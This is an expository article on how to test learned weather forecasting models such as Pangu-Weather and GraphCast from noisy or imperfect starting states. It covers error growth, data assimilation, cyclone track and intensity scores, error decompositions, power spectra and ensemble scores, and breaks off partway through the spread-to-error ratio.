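# Testing AI forecasting models with imperfect initial conditions: design principles and limits

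## Starting states, their errors and how the errors grow

A weather forecast begins from a starting state, or initial condition, which is the full set of temperatures, winds, pressures and humidities from which a model computes what comes next. Nobody knows that state exactly, because instruments cover the globe unevenly and have errors. These initial errors grow during the forecast because the atmosphere is chaotic. Two states that differ only slightly drift apart until they are no more alike than two days picked at random from the same season.

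For decades, forecasting centres relied on physics-based models, which advance the state in time by solving the equations of motion numerically. These models now compete with learned forecasters, which are neural networks trained on past data to advance the state. Several learned models match or beat physics-based ones in medium-range forecasting (roughly the first two weeks), according to *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026). One of them, AIFS, entered operational service at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) in February 2025.

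Testing an AI forecasting model with imperfect starting states means running it from a state that is noisy, incomplete or inconsistent and examining the effect on the forecast. The result means little without some idea of what errors real starting states contain and how fast those errors would grow in the real atmosphere.

### One step, repeated

A learned forecasting model represents the atmosphere as a stack of maps. Pangu-Weather, an early and much-studied example, uses five quantities (temperature, humidity, two wind components and the height of the pressure surface) at each of 13 pressure levels, plus four more at the ground, all on a quarter-degree grid. That makes 69 maps of about a million points each, or about 72 million numbers.

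The network takes those numbers for one moment and returns them for a fixed time later. Pangu-Weather comes in separate versions for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, as *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) notes. For anything longer, the output becomes the next input. If $x_n$ is the state after $n$ steps and $F$ is the network, then

$$x_{n+1} = F(x_n).$$

Researchers call the resulting chain a rollout. A ten-day forecast in six-hour steps takes 40 passes through $F$, with no new observations after the start. Any error in $x_0$ goes through all 40 passes, and each pass can add more.

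The network learns $F$ from ERA5, ECMWF's hourly record of the global atmosphere since 1940 on a 31 km grid. ECMWF produced this reanalysis by running one fixed system over past observations. Developers take pairs of ERA5 states one step apart and adjust the network until its output for the earlier state is close to the later one, usually by minimising the squared difference. Some then also train on short rollouts. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), a model for forecasts several weeks ahead, was trained first on single 24-hour steps and then on rollouts of three steps. ERA5 will keep this role for a while, since Hersbach, Bell and colleagues, in *ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, expect the first data from its successor towards the end of 2027.

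Training on squared differences blurs a model's forecasts when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a storm is equally likely to pass north or south of an island. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the two outcomes, a shallow low spread across both tracks, which the atmosphere never produces. Garg and colleagues found that fine-scale energy was missing from every model they examined that was trained this way.

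The training pairs also contain only states that ERA5's own system produced. Meteorologists interviewed for *Regimes of Scale in AI Meteorology* (2026) called this "a model training a model". The pairs don't determine what $F$ should do with a state that no such system would produce, such as one with an independent random number added at every grid point, so the network's output for that state is extrapolation.

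### Where the starting state comes from

ERA5 cannot start a real-time forecast because even its preliminary version appears about five days late (Seo, Brenowitz and colleagues, 2026, *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting*). Real-time forecasts start instead from an operational analysis, which is a best estimate of the state of the atmosphere at a given time.

Data assimilation turns observations into an analysis. Observations alone leave gaps, so assimilation also uses a short forecast from the previous analysis, called the background, which carries information from earlier observations. ECMWF's *Fact sheet* describes assimilation as a slight adjustment of that forecast towards the new measurements. ECMWF's analysis, which is the starting state for both its physics-based model and AIFS, draws on more than 20 million observations in each 12-hour cycle, according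 to *GraphDOP* (2024). That is well short of the 72 million values in Pangu-Weather's comparatively coarse state, so the background has to supply the rest.

ECMWF's method, 4D-Var, searches for the correction $\delta x$ to the background that minimises a cost. Leaving out two smaller terms, ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026) gives it as

$$J(\delta x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta x^{T} B^{-1} \delta x + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(H\delta x - d)^{T} R^{-1} (H\delta x - d).$$

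Here $d$ is the difference between the observations and the values the background implies for them, and $H$ converts a change in the state into the change the instruments would have measured. The matrices $B$ and $R$ hold the expected sizes and correlations of the errors in the background and in the observations. The first and second terms penalize departures from the background and from the observations, respectively.

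For a single temperature, minimizing the cost function gives a weighted average of the background and the observation. Suppose the background gives 10 °C, a thermometer reads 12 °C, and each typically errs by 1 °C. The analysis is then 11 °C. If the two errors are independent, the analysis typically errs by about 0.7 °C, which is smaller than the error of either input but not zero.

With millions of numbers the minimum lies at

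$$\delta x_a = B H^{T} (H B H^{T} + R)^{-1} d,$$

and the $B$ on the left explains much of what analysis errors look like.

### Errors with a pattern

Every correction that assimilation makes is a combination of the columns of $B$, and each column spreads over a neighbourhood. This spread is deliberate, since it lets one weather balloon improve the estimate for the surrounding area where there are no observations. But a balloon that reads a degree too warm also makes the estimate too warm across that area, not only at the balloon's location. The size of the affected area depends on the observing network. For the years before 2000, Hersbach, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *The ERA5 global reanalysis*, used a version of $B$ that spreads the sparser observations of that time over larger distances. The background's errors are smooth too, because a forecast typically goes wrong by putting a real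 weather system in slightly the wrong place.

Errors are also correlated across variables. Away from the equator, large-scale winds blow nearly along lines of equal pressure, so an analysis that misplaces a low gets pressure, wind and temperature wrong together. ECMWF builds such relations, which it calls "balance", into $B$. A correction to the rotation of the wind then also adjusts temperature and surface pressure, and a correction to temperature inside cloud also adjusts humidity. An error in one observation therefore becomes a coherent, physically plausible error in the analysis. White noise, which is random error drawn independently at every grid point, has no correlation between grid points or between variables.

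Errors in the starting state also vary by region. To estimate the uncertainty of ERA5, Hersbach and colleagues ran the assimilation ten times, nine of them with random errors added to the observations and the model, and measured the scatter among the runs. In 1980 the scatter in temperature was smallest in the lower atmosphere of the Northern Hemisphere, where most of the weather balloons flew, and quite large high above the tropics. By 2017 the system took in about 30 times as many observations, and the scatter had shrunk almost everywhere.

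That scatter mainly measures random error and does not show a bias common to all ten runs. ERA5, for example, has a known temperature bias in the lower stratosphere for 2000 to 2006, which *AIFS-SUBS* avoided by using a corrected version of the upper levels. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) cites earlier work showing that where observations are sparse, assimilation carries the physics-based model's systematic errors into the analysis. Comparing two analyses may not reveal such biases. *HealDA* (Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) warns that the difference between ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analysis probably understates ERA5's true error, because the two share data, components and perhaps biases.

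### How fast an error grows

Gupta and colleagues summarise the growth of forecast error in one line:

$$\lVert \delta x_t \rVert \approx \lVert \delta x_0 \rVert \, e^{(\lambda + \delta\lambda)\,t}$$

The left side is the overall size of the error at lead time $t$, the time between the start of the forecast and the moment it predicts. $\delta x_0$ is the difference between the starting state and the true atmosphere. $\lambda$ is the rate at which nearby states of the atmosphere diverge, and $\delta\lambda$ is the extra rate due to the model.

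Suppose error doubles every day, which is roughly the figure that Gupta and colleagues give for the atmosphere. A forecast with a starting error of 1 unit then has errors of 2, 4, 8 and 16 units on days one to four. Start with an error of 2 units instead and the sequence runs 4, 8, 16, 32. On every day the worse start has the error that the better start reaches one day later, so doubling the initial error costs one day of lead time. In general, multiplying the initial error by $k$ costs

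$$\frac{\ln k}{\lambda + \delta\lambda}$$

days. An analysis with 10% more error costs a little over three hours, and one with 50% more costs about 14 hours.

These conversions are only as accurate as the growth rate they use. Garg and colleagues put the atmosphere's fastest rate at 0.35 to 0.5 per day, so errors double in about 1.4 to 2 days rather than one. At the slow end of that range, doubling the starting error reduces lead time by two days. A tester who wants to convert an error into lost lead time should estimate the rate from the model's own error curve rather than use a published one.

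A worse starting state puts a forecast behind by the same amount of time throughout, whereas a worse model puts it further behind as lead time increases. If a model's flaws raise the error growth rate by 10%, its forecast is half a day behind at day five and a full day behind at day ten. When error is plotted against lead time, the curves from a good and a bad start are therefore parallel, while those from a good and a bad model spread apart.

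Smoothing also lowers $\delta\lambda$, so a low value does not always mean a good model. A forecast that blurs its storms as the days go by has a lower squared error than one that keeps them sharp but puts them in the wrong place. Gupta and colleagues count several common training techniques, including training on longer rollouts, as ways of suppressing error like this without making forecasts more realistic.

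No one can cleanly divide a single forecast's error between the starting state and the model, either. Vonich and Hakim took GraphCast, another widely used learned forecaster, and searched for changes that would bring its ten-day forecasts closer to ERA5. Changing only the starting state and changing only the network's weights gave similar improvements, as did a range of combinations. A change to the starting state that improves the forecast may therefore correct an error in that state, or it may add an error that offsets the model's.

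### Where the relation breaks down

The relation is least accurate in the first hours because it describes errors that have already taken on the shapes that the atmosphere amplifies, which a newly added perturbation (a deliberate change to the starting state) usually has not. The mismatch can be drastic in learned forecasters. *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather strongly damps random perturbations in its very first step, so the early growth rate is negative. Similarly, Vonich and Hakim had to add a penalty on small-scale noise to their search for better starting states because the model can remove such noise so quickly that it barely affects the rest of the forecast. Gupta and colleagues treat the first 24 hours as a settling-in period and look for steady growth only after that.

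The relation also fails when the starting state is perfect. If $\delta x_0$ is zero, the predicted error stays zero forever, but an imperfect model introduces new errors at every step. The formula includes these errors in the growth rate, which is tolerable when the starting error is large but misleading when it is tiny.

At the other end comes saturation, the stage at which forecast error is as large as the difference between unrelated states and has nowhere left to go. A common way to include it is logistic growth, in which the rate falls towards zero as the error nears its ceiling; *Multi-Day Stochastic Dispatch for Power Systems With Long-Duration Storage* (2026), for example, uses it to generate realistic forecast errors for planning electricity supply. With a ceiling of 100 units and an initial doubling time of one day, the two starts from the example above develop like this:

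| Error after | 0 days | 3 days | 5 days | 7 days | 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, start 1 | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 1,024 |
| Exponential, start 2 | 2 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 2,048 |
| Logistic, start 1 | 1 | 7.5 | 24 | 56 | 91 |
| Logistic, start 2 | 2 | 14 | 40 | 72 | 95 |

By day ten, doubling the starting error raises the forecast error by about 5%. The two logistic curves are still one day apart, but both are so flat that the lag would be hard to detect in real, noisy scores. A test that reports only day-ten error will therefore make almost any starting state look harmless. In practice, Seo and colleagues see the differences between forecasts from different analyses fade as lead time increases.

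The height of the ceiling depends on the kind of forecast. Let $f$ be the forecast, $u$ the truth and $c$ climatology, the long-term average for the place and season. With bars for averages over the map, the mean squared error splits into

$$\overline{(f-u)^2} = \overline{(f-c)^2} + \overline{(u-c)^2} - 2\,\overline{(f-c)(u-c)},$$

an identity that Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, use to detect models that drift away from the seasons. Write $\sigma^2$ for the typical value of the middle term, the ordinary variability of the weather. A forecast that still looks like real weather but has lost all connection with the truth has a first term of $\sigma^2$ as well and a last term of about zero, so its error is $2\sigma^2$. A forecast that simply returns climatology scores $\sigma^2$. Measured as a root-mean-square error, useless but realistic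 weather is therefore about 41% worse than no forecast at all, and a model that blurs towards the average levels off at the lower figure.

A single $\lambda$ also doesn't capture differences between scales. Below the size of ordinary weather systems, smaller-scale errors saturate earlier and at a lower level than larger-scale ones, as *Model Training, Data Assimilation, and Forecast Experiments with a Hybrid Atmospheric Model* (2025) describes. If the growth rate keeps rising as the initial error shrinks (the butterfly effect in its strict sense), each halving of that error adds less forecast lead time than the one before.

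### Three meanings of "robust"

Calling a learned forecaster robust to errors in its starting state can mean three things. The first is retained accuracy, meaning that the forecast from the disturbed start is about as close to the truth as the control run, which is the same model's forecast from the undisturbed start. The second is plausible output, meaning that the forecast still looks like weather and does not reach absurd values. The third and most demanding is correct response, meaning that a change to the start alters the forecast as it would have altered the real atmosphere.

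Retained accuracy and plausible output, even together, do not establish that a model responds correctly to its starting state. Suppose a forecaster ignores its input and always returns climatology. Adding noise to its starting state, deleting half the observations or starting it from the wrong day leaves its error at $\sigma^2$, so it retains all of its accuracy, although that accuracy is poor. Its output is also plausible, at least in that the temperatures suit the season and no rollout becomes unstable. An average map contains no storms, so it does not look like any actual day, but a forecaster could instead return the stored ERA5 map for the same date in 1997, storms included. Its error would be higher, at about $2\sigma^2$, but would still not depend on the starting state. Both forecasters give identical forecasts from two different starting states, whereas in the real atmosphere the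 difference between those states would double within a day or two.

Actual learned forecasters do far better than this over the first week or so, but milder forms of the same failure occur. Lehmann and colleagues ran Pangu-Weather forward for two years and found no blow-up in any of the nine variables they checked. By their measure, though, its surface temperatures had lost the seasonal cycle after 126 days, and the model settled into a global state that no longer changed. In another experiment they gave AIFS and a second model, Aurora, the atmosphere of 1 January with a date input of 1 June. Within days both forecasts had shifted to the June seasonal cycle and looked like reasonable June weather, so the date had influenced them more than the starting state had. The input contradicts itself, so no forecast is strictly right. A real January atmosphere under a June sun would also warm up, but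 presumably over much longer than a few days.

A forecasting model can have to lose accuracy to respond correctly to a changed starting state. If a tester moves a developing storm in the starting state by 200 km, the real atmosphere would produce different weather a week later, so a model that responds correctly will lose roughly as much accuracy as the growth relation predicts. A model that loses none has ignored the change. Ignoring it may be sensible if the change is noise of a kind that no real atmosphere contains. Deciding which case applies requires knowing what the atmosphere would have done from the altered start, and nobody can rerun the atmosphere to find out. Testers usually use a physics-based model instead, which has errors of its own.

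## Measures of forecast degradation

A tester who disturbs a starting state can compare the resulting forecast with the truth or with the control run. The difference from the truth is the total error, which includes everything that was already wrong with the control run. The difference from the control run is the response to the perturbation alone. If $e_c$ is the control run's error at a grid point, $r$ the response and $e_p$ the error of the perturbed forecast, then $e_p = e_c + r$, and averaging the squares over the map gives

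$$\overline{e_p^2} = \overline{e_c^2} + \overline{r^2} + 2\,\overline{e_c r}.$$

The last term is positive if the perturbation mostly pushes the forecast further in the direction of its existing error, and negative if it mostly pushes the forecast the opposite way.

Small responses to a perturbation are hard to detect from total error. If the control run has an error of 10 units and the perturbation adds a response of 3 units that is uncorrelated with that error, the total error rises to $\sqrt{109}$, or about 10.4. This 4% increase is easily lost among the ordinary differences between forecasts. Total error can also miss large responses. If the control run puts a storm 100 km east of its true position and the perturbed run puts it 100 km west, both runs have the same error even though the perturbation moved the storm by 200 km.

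The response does not measure forecast quality. A response of 200 km may mean that a good forecast got worse or that a bad one improved. A response of zero may mean that the model correctly removed meaningless noise or that it does not use its starting state.

A test repeated with fresh noise still needs both comparisons. In *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2*, Lizerbram, Stevenson and colleagues (2025) ran a learned forecaster from NVIDIA 30 times at each noise level and plotted the mean and standard deviation of the track errors. The standard deviation shows how much the size of the error varied between runs, not how widely the forecast positions were scattered. If the 30 runs placed the storm at evenly spaced points on a circle 100 km from its true centre, every error would be 100 km and the standard deviation would be zero.

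### Track error

For a tropical cyclone the basic measure is track error. The National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification* page defines it as the great-circle distance, the shortest path over the globe, between the forecast position and the "best track" position, which the centre's analysts work out from all the available data after the storm. With latitudes $\varphi$, longitudes $\lambda$, subscripts $f$ for forecast and $o$ for observed, and the Earth's radius $R$ (6,371 km),

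$$d = 2R\arcsin\sqrt{\sin^2\frac{\varphi_f-\varphi_o}{2}+\cos\varphi_f\cos\varphi_o\sin^2\frac{\lambda_f-\lambda_o}{2}}.$$

In *Forecast Verification Report*, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) give the centre's mean error for the 2025 Atlantic season as 20 nautical miles (37 km) at 12 hours and 162 nautical miles (300 km) at five days. They explain that the error isn't zero even at hour 0 because analysts deliberately smooth the best track, so it can lie 5 to 10 miles or more from where a well-observed eye was.

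Lizerbram and colleagues condense a whole forecast into one number, the mean trajectory error, by averaging the distance over the $N$ forecast times:

$$\mathrm{MTE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} d_n.$$

Averaging a storm's position error over the whole forecast discards the order of the errors. A forecast storm that stays 100 km off course has a mean error of 100 km, and so does one that starts in the right place and drifts steadily until it is 200 km off. The constant error may come only from a misplaced starting position that the forecast carries along. The growing error means that the forecast storm is moving in the wrong direction or at the wrong speed, and its final position error is twice as large. A plot of error against lead time distinguishes the two cases.

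Distance also has no direction. Let $\theta$ be the storm's observed heading and $\beta$ the bearing from its observed position to its forecast position. Over distances of a few hundred kilometres, where the Earth's curvature matters little, the error splits into

$$d_{\text{along}} = d\cos(\beta-\theta), \qquad d_{\text{cross}} = d\sin(\beta-\theta).$$

*Revealing the Potential of Learnable Perturbation Ensemble Forecast Model* (2025) treats along-track error as positive when the forecast position is ahead of the storm, and cross-track error as positive when it is to the right. Along-track error is mostly a timing error. If a storm is moving at 20 km/h, a forecast 100 km behind it is five hours late, whereas a cross-track error of 100 km can put the predicted landfall at a different city.

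The split depends on the storm's heading, which is noisy when the storm moves slowly or loops. *TCBench* (2026), a benchmark for cyclone forecasts, mentions measuring the heading from the storm's position 12 hours earlier as a less noisy option. The split is then undefined at the start of a storm's record.

The grid spacing limits how precisely a tester can measure a storm's position. Points on a quarter-degree grid are 28 km apart from north to south and, at 35°N, 23 km apart from west to east, so the true pressure minimum can lie up to 18 km from the nearest grid point. For a single storm, a difference of 10 or 20 km between two forecasts means little unless the tester interpolates between points.

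Locating the storm's centre can also introduce error. Lizerbram and colleagues use the point of lowest sea-level pressure, which works well for a strong storm on a smooth map but can fail badly on a map with white noise. A box of 10° by 20° contains 3,321 quarter-degree points, and the lowest of that many independent random numbers is typically about 3.5 standard deviations below the mean. Noise with a standard deviation of 5 hPa would produce a false minimum about 18 hPa deep, deeper than many real tropical storms, until the model smooths it away.

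A smaller search area reduces that risk. *Learning to Advect* (2026) looks for the minimum only in a window around the storm's last known position. But every window contains a lowest point, even if it no longer contains a storm. If the window follows the true storm, it also caps the error, because the forecast centre can't be further away than the window's edge.

Stricter tracking programs require the minimum to look like a cyclone. They sometimes find none, so the tester has to decide how to handle the missing positions. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) averages errors only over storms and lead times for which every model still has a track. This is fair between models, but it can mislead in a perturbation test. If noise eliminates the weak storms, only the strong ones remain in the average. Cangialosi and colleagues find that official track errors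 are smaller for storms that start out stronger, so the mean error could fall as the noise increases. The tester therefore needs to report the share of storms lost alongside the track error.

A track can also be accurate for reasons that have little to do with the starting state. Hurricane forecasters check for this with CLIPER5, a statistical model that uses climatology and persistence, such as the storm's current motion, and no information about the surrounding atmosphere. If $e_b$ is its error and $e_f$ the forecast's, skill is

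$$s = 100\,\frac{e_b - e_f}{e_b}\ \text{per cent}.$$

The official Atlantic forecasts of 2025 had a skill of 52% at 12 hours and 72% at two days, relative to the CLIPER5 baseline. Cangialosi and colleagues caution that this baseline is probably less useful for a single storm than for a season. Even so, a track forecast that stays accurate under heavy noise is much less impressive if CLIPER5 would have done as well.

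### Intensity error

Intensity error is the absolute difference between forecast and observed strength. The hurricane centre measures strength by the highest sustained wind, whereas *Learning to Advect* uses the lowest central pressure. The absolute error is the same for a model that always makes storms 10 hPa too weak and one that makes them 10 hPa too weak half the time and 10 hPa too strong the other half, but the mean signed error differs.

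Comparison with the control run matters because learned forecasters tend to weaken storms even from an undisturbed start. If the control storm is already 20 hPa too shallow, noise that deepens it by 5 hPa will count as an improvement. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, point out that ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of cyclones, so a forecast storm that matches ERA5 may still be too weak. They also find that track and intensity errors are only moderately correlated. A good track is therefore weak evidence of good intensity, and Lizerbram and colleagues found accurate tracks for storms that were too weak.

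### The distribution of errors at the last step

Track and intensity describe one storm. To judge the rest of the map, Lizerbram and colleagues subtract the true sea-level pressure from the forecast at every grid point and plot a histogram of the differences at the last step, beside one for the start. In the region around the storm they also follow the steps in between, through quantiles and a few summary numbers. With $\varepsilon_i$ for the error at point $i$, the usual summary numbers are the mean $b$, the standard deviation $s$, and

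$$\text{skewness} = \overline{\left(\frac{\varepsilon_i-b}{s}\right)^3}, \qquad \text{excess kurtosis} = \overline{\left(\frac{\varepsilon_i-b}{s}\right)^4}-3.$$

The mean error is the bias, and the standard deviation is the typical size of the errors left after removing it. Skewness and excess kurtosis are both zero for a bell curve. Positive skewness means the largest errors are mostly overestimates, while high kurtosis means a few points have far larger errors than the rest. Quantiles give similar information in hPa. For example, if the 5th and 95th percentiles are −3 and +3 but the maximum is +30, the forecast is badly wrong in a small area.

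If a forecast leaves out a storm 40 hPa deep, the pressure error is +40 hPa at the storm's centre, and the error histogram has a long right tail. If the forecast instead contains the storm at full strength but far from its true position, the error is +40 hPa at the true position and −40 hPa where the forecast put the storm. The two tails balance, so skewness is near zero while kurtosis stays high.

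A forecast that puts a storm in the wrong place can have twice the squared error of one that leaves the storm out, although most people would call it the better forecast. Meteorologists call this the double penalty.

A histogram of forecast errors doesn't record where they occur, so it cannot distinguish large errors concentrated in one region from the same errors scattered over the globe. A global histogram also hides errors in storms, because cyclones occupy only about 0.5% of grid points in global climate simulations, a figure that Chalumeau and colleagues cite. On a regular latitude-longitude grid, half the points lie poleward of 45°, in 29% of the Earth's area, so averages need weights proportional to area to keep the polar regions from counting too much.

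### Splitting the squared error

A narrow histogram centred on zero looks like the mark of a good forecast. To see what it really requires, let $a_f$ and $a_t$ be the anomalies of the forecast and the truth, meaning their departures from climatology. Write each as its average over the map plus a remainder, $a_f = \overline{a_f} + a_f'$ and $a_t = \overline{a_t} + a_t'$. The error is then

$$a_f - a_t = b + (a_f' - a_t'), \qquad b = \overline{a_f}-\overline{a_t}.$$

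Squaring and averaging removes the cross term, because the remainders average to zero:

$$\overline{(a_f-a_t)^2} = b^2 + \overline{(a_f')^2} + \overline{(a_t')^2} - 2\,\overline{a_f'a_t'}.$$

With $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_t$ for the standard deviations of the two anomalies and $\rho$ for their correlation, this becomes

$$\mathrm{MSE} = b^2 + \sigma_f^2 + \sigma_t^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_f\sigma_t.$$

Only the last term measures agreement between the forecast and the actual weather. The bias $b$ can be close to zero without such agreement. For global sea-level pressure it nearly always is, because the total mass of air hardly changes, so any plausible map must have roughly the right average.

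Suppose there is no bias and both standard deviations are 10 hPa. A realistic state from an unrelated day has $\rho = 0$ and a root-mean-square error (RMSE) of $\sqrt{200}$, or 14.1 hPa. Climatology has $\sigma_f = 0$ and an error of 10 hPa. A forecast with modest skill, $\rho = 0.5$, has the same error as climatology if its weather systems are at full strength.

That forecast could lower its error by weakening its own weather. The MSE is smallest where its derivative with respect to $\sigma_f$, $2\sigma_f - 2\rho\sigma_t$, is zero. So the best strength is $\sigma_f = \rho\sigma_t$, here 5 hPa, and the error there is

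$$\sigma_t\sqrt{1-\rho^2} = 8.7\ \text{hPa}.$$

Halving the strength of every forecast high and low reduces the error by 13%, though it adds no information about the weather. The gain from such damping is small when the forecast is good (the error falls from 6.3 to 6.0 hPa at $\rho = 0.8$) and large when it is poor (12.6 to 9.8 hPa at $\rho = 0.2$). Models trained on squared error therefore blur uncertain forecasts.

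In this example, climatology's histogram has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 hPa. The full-strength forecast with some skill has the same mean and standard deviation, while an unrelated but realistic day has a wider histogram. A narrow histogram centred on zero therefore does not prove skill. A histogram that narrows during the forecast also does not show that the model is recovering the true weather, because the model may only be replacing noise with something close to the seasonal average. Lizerbram and colleagues saw histograms centred near zero even in forecasts started from purely random numbers. Testers can compare the forecast's histogram with one for climatology and one for the same date in another year. A forecast whose histogram is no narrower than climatology's has no demonstrated skill by this measure.

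### Correlation and activity

The correlation $\rho$ in the decomposition is itself a standard score, the anomaly correlation coefficient:

$$\rho = \frac{\overline{a_f'a_t'}}{\sigma_f\sigma_t}.$$

Subtracting climatology before computing the correlation is essential, because any two global temperature maps correlate strongly just from the tropics being warm and the poles cold. ECMWF (2015) puts the limit of useful skill for the largest weather patterns at a correlation of about 0.6, based on experience. It notes that a forecast with anomalies as large as those observed has the same error as climatology when the correlation is 0.5. It also warns that the correlation depends on the type of weather. It can be low when the flow is close to normal, because the anomalies are small, and high during a persistent blocking pattern, while RMSE often changes in the opposite direction. Two starting dates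 may therefore differ in correlation for reasons unrelated to the perturbation.

Anomaly correlation ($\rho$) detects misplaced patterns, but bias and uniform damping have no effect on it. For example, halving every forecast anomaly leaves $\rho$ unchanged. However, a model can raise its correlation by smoothing out small, unpredictable features while keeping the large ones.

The companion measure is forecast activity, which *The rise of data-driven weather forecasting* (2023) defines as the standard deviation of the forecast anomaly, $\sigma_f$. A $\sigma_f$ below $\sigma_t$ indicates damping. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, cite a 7% deficit for GraphCast at day ten, which makes it one of the less blurred learned models.

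A forecast can have the right amount of activity for the wrong reason, because leftover noise adds to $\sigma_f$ just as real storms do. In Vonich and Hakim's runs, GraphCast regained activity after about day 15 and had too much after days 25 to 30. They attribute this to a known instability rather than to better simulation of the weather.

### Information error and noise error

Bonavita and Geer (2025), in *Forecast verification using Information and Noise*, combine correlation and activity in a way that makes damping visible. They treat a map as an arrow with one dimension per grid point and divide the forecast anomaly into a part that points along the true anomaly and a part at right angles to it. The first has length $\rho\sigma_f$. Whatever it lacks or exceeds relative to $\sigma_t$ is the information error, and the length of the perpendicular part is the noise error:

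$$\mathrm{IE} = |\sigma_t - \rho\sigma_f|, \qquad \mathrm{NE} = \sigma_f\sqrt{1-\rho^2}.$$

By Pythagoras, $\mathrm{IE}^2 + \mathrm{NE}^2$ equals the mean squared error once the bias is removed. The 10 hPa example, with one case added, comes out as follows:

| Forecast | $\sigma_f$ | $\rho$ | RMSE | Information error | Noise error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated but realistic state | 10 | 0 | 14.1 | 10 | 10 |
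| Climatology | 0 | undefined | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Some skill, full strength | 10 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 8.7 |
| Some skill, optimally damped | 5 | 0.5 | 8.7 | 7.5 | 4.3 |
| Perfect pattern, half strength | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Damping lowers the RMSE from 10 to 8.7 but raises the information error from 5 to 7.5. The same effect appears in real forecasts. Over a year of forecasts, Bonavita and Geer found that GraphCast had a lower RMSE than ECMWF's physics-based model for both the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface and the temperature near the ground. GraphCast also had a lower information error for height. For near-ground temperature and other surface variables, the physics-based model's information error was as low or lower, so much of GraphCast's RMSE lead there came from reduced activity.

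Bonavita and Geer go further and interpret information error as a measure of intrinsic predictive ability. In their summary, *Separating the signal from the noise* (2026), they stress that post-processing cannot improve that ability. The last row of the table is a problem for this interpretation, because doubling that forecast's anomalies, a very simple form of post-processing, makes it perfect.

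The difficulty affects one of the paper's main examples. At day ten, the average of ECMWF's ensemble had an anomaly correlation above 0.7, against about 0.6 for the single unperturbed forecast, but it contained less information by the paper's measure because averaging had damped it. Rescaling the average to full strength reduces its information error, by the paper's formulas, to about $0.3\sigma_t$, below the unperturbed forecast's $0.4\sigma_t$. Information error is best regarded as a score that penalises damping, which is useful in a robustness test but does not measure what a model could predict after correction.

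A forecast with no information has an information error of $\sigma_t$ on average, but in a small sample chance alone can push it lower. Vonich and Hakim therefore set a stricter benchmark for their 61 forecasts. They took the smallest correlation significant at the 1% level, 0.32, and treated an information error below $0.68\sigma_t$ as evidence of skill.

### Power spectra

Activity is a single total, whereas a power spectrum divides it by scale. For anomalies $a_j$ at $N$ equally spaced points around a circle of latitude, the power in the pattern with $k$ waves around the circle is

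$$S_k = 2\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=0}^{N-1} a_j\,e^{-2\pi i jk/N}\right|^2.$$

These powers sum to the variance around the circle. Real weather has most of its variance in long waves, while white noise has equal power at every $k$. Adding white noise with a standard deviation of 1 hPa to a field with a standard deviation of 10 hPa raises total activity by only 0.5%, but at the shortest wavelengths the noise may be many times larger than the real signal. Spectra at successive lead times therefore show how fast a model removes injected noise and whether it also removes real detail.

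The absolute value in the formula discards the position of each wave, so shifting the whole pattern 1,000 km east does not change the spectrum. A correct spectrum is therefore necessary but far from sufficient for a realistic forecast, and it is no evidence of accuracy. Realism still deserves a separate check. Ben-Bouallègue (2026), in *What is a realistic forecast?*, notes that learned models have improved on standard scores such as RMSE while meteorologists continue to question whether their forecasts are realistic.

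### Scores for ensembles

Many tests run a model from a set of perturbed starting states and treat the results as an ensemble. The usual score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, give it in two equivalent forms. If $F(x)$ is the forecast probability of a value no higher than $x$, and $y$ is what happened,

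$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F(x)-\mathbb{1}\{y\le x\}\right)^2dx = \mathbb{E}|Y-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|Y-Y'|,$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are independent draws from the forecast. The second form is easier to read: average distance from the truth, less half the average distance between draws. Suppose the temperature turns out to be 10 °C and the forecast gives equal chances to 8 and 12. The average distance from the truth is 2 degrees. Two draws differ by 4 degrees half the time and by nothing otherwise, so half their average distance is 1, and the score is 1. A single forecast of 12 scores 2, its absolute error.

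CRPS penalises both wrong forecasts and misplaced confidence. Testers usually compute it point by point, so it misses errors in how values at different points relate to each other. Reshuffling the ensemble members independently at every grid point would make each map physically unrealistic but leave the score unchanged. Good local scores can also hide a specific weakness. In regions around cyclones, Chalumeau and colleagues found that GenCast, a learned ensemble model, had a CRPS 3 to 5% lower than FourCastNet 3 over most lead times, but underestimated peak winds by more than FourCastNet 3 did at short and intermediate lead times.

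Gneiting and colleagues also use CRPS to compare single forecasts whose scaling differs. Their "potential CRPS" converts each model's output into the probability forecast that would have scored best in hindsight, provided that a higher output never means a lower prediction, and then scores the result. In a simulation of four forecasts that contained identical information on different scales, the RMSE ranged from 7.6 to 12.5, while the potential CRPS was 3.52 for all four. The potential CRPS is closer to a measure of what a model could predict after correction, but it would not detect noise that weakened every forecast anomaly by the same factor.

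The spread-to-error ratio asks less of an ensemble. Spread is the square root of the average variance $s^2$ among the members, and error is the RMSE of their mean $\bar f$ against the truth $u$:

$$R = \frac{\sqrt{\overline{s^2}}}{\sqrt{\overline{(\bar f-u)^2}}}.$$

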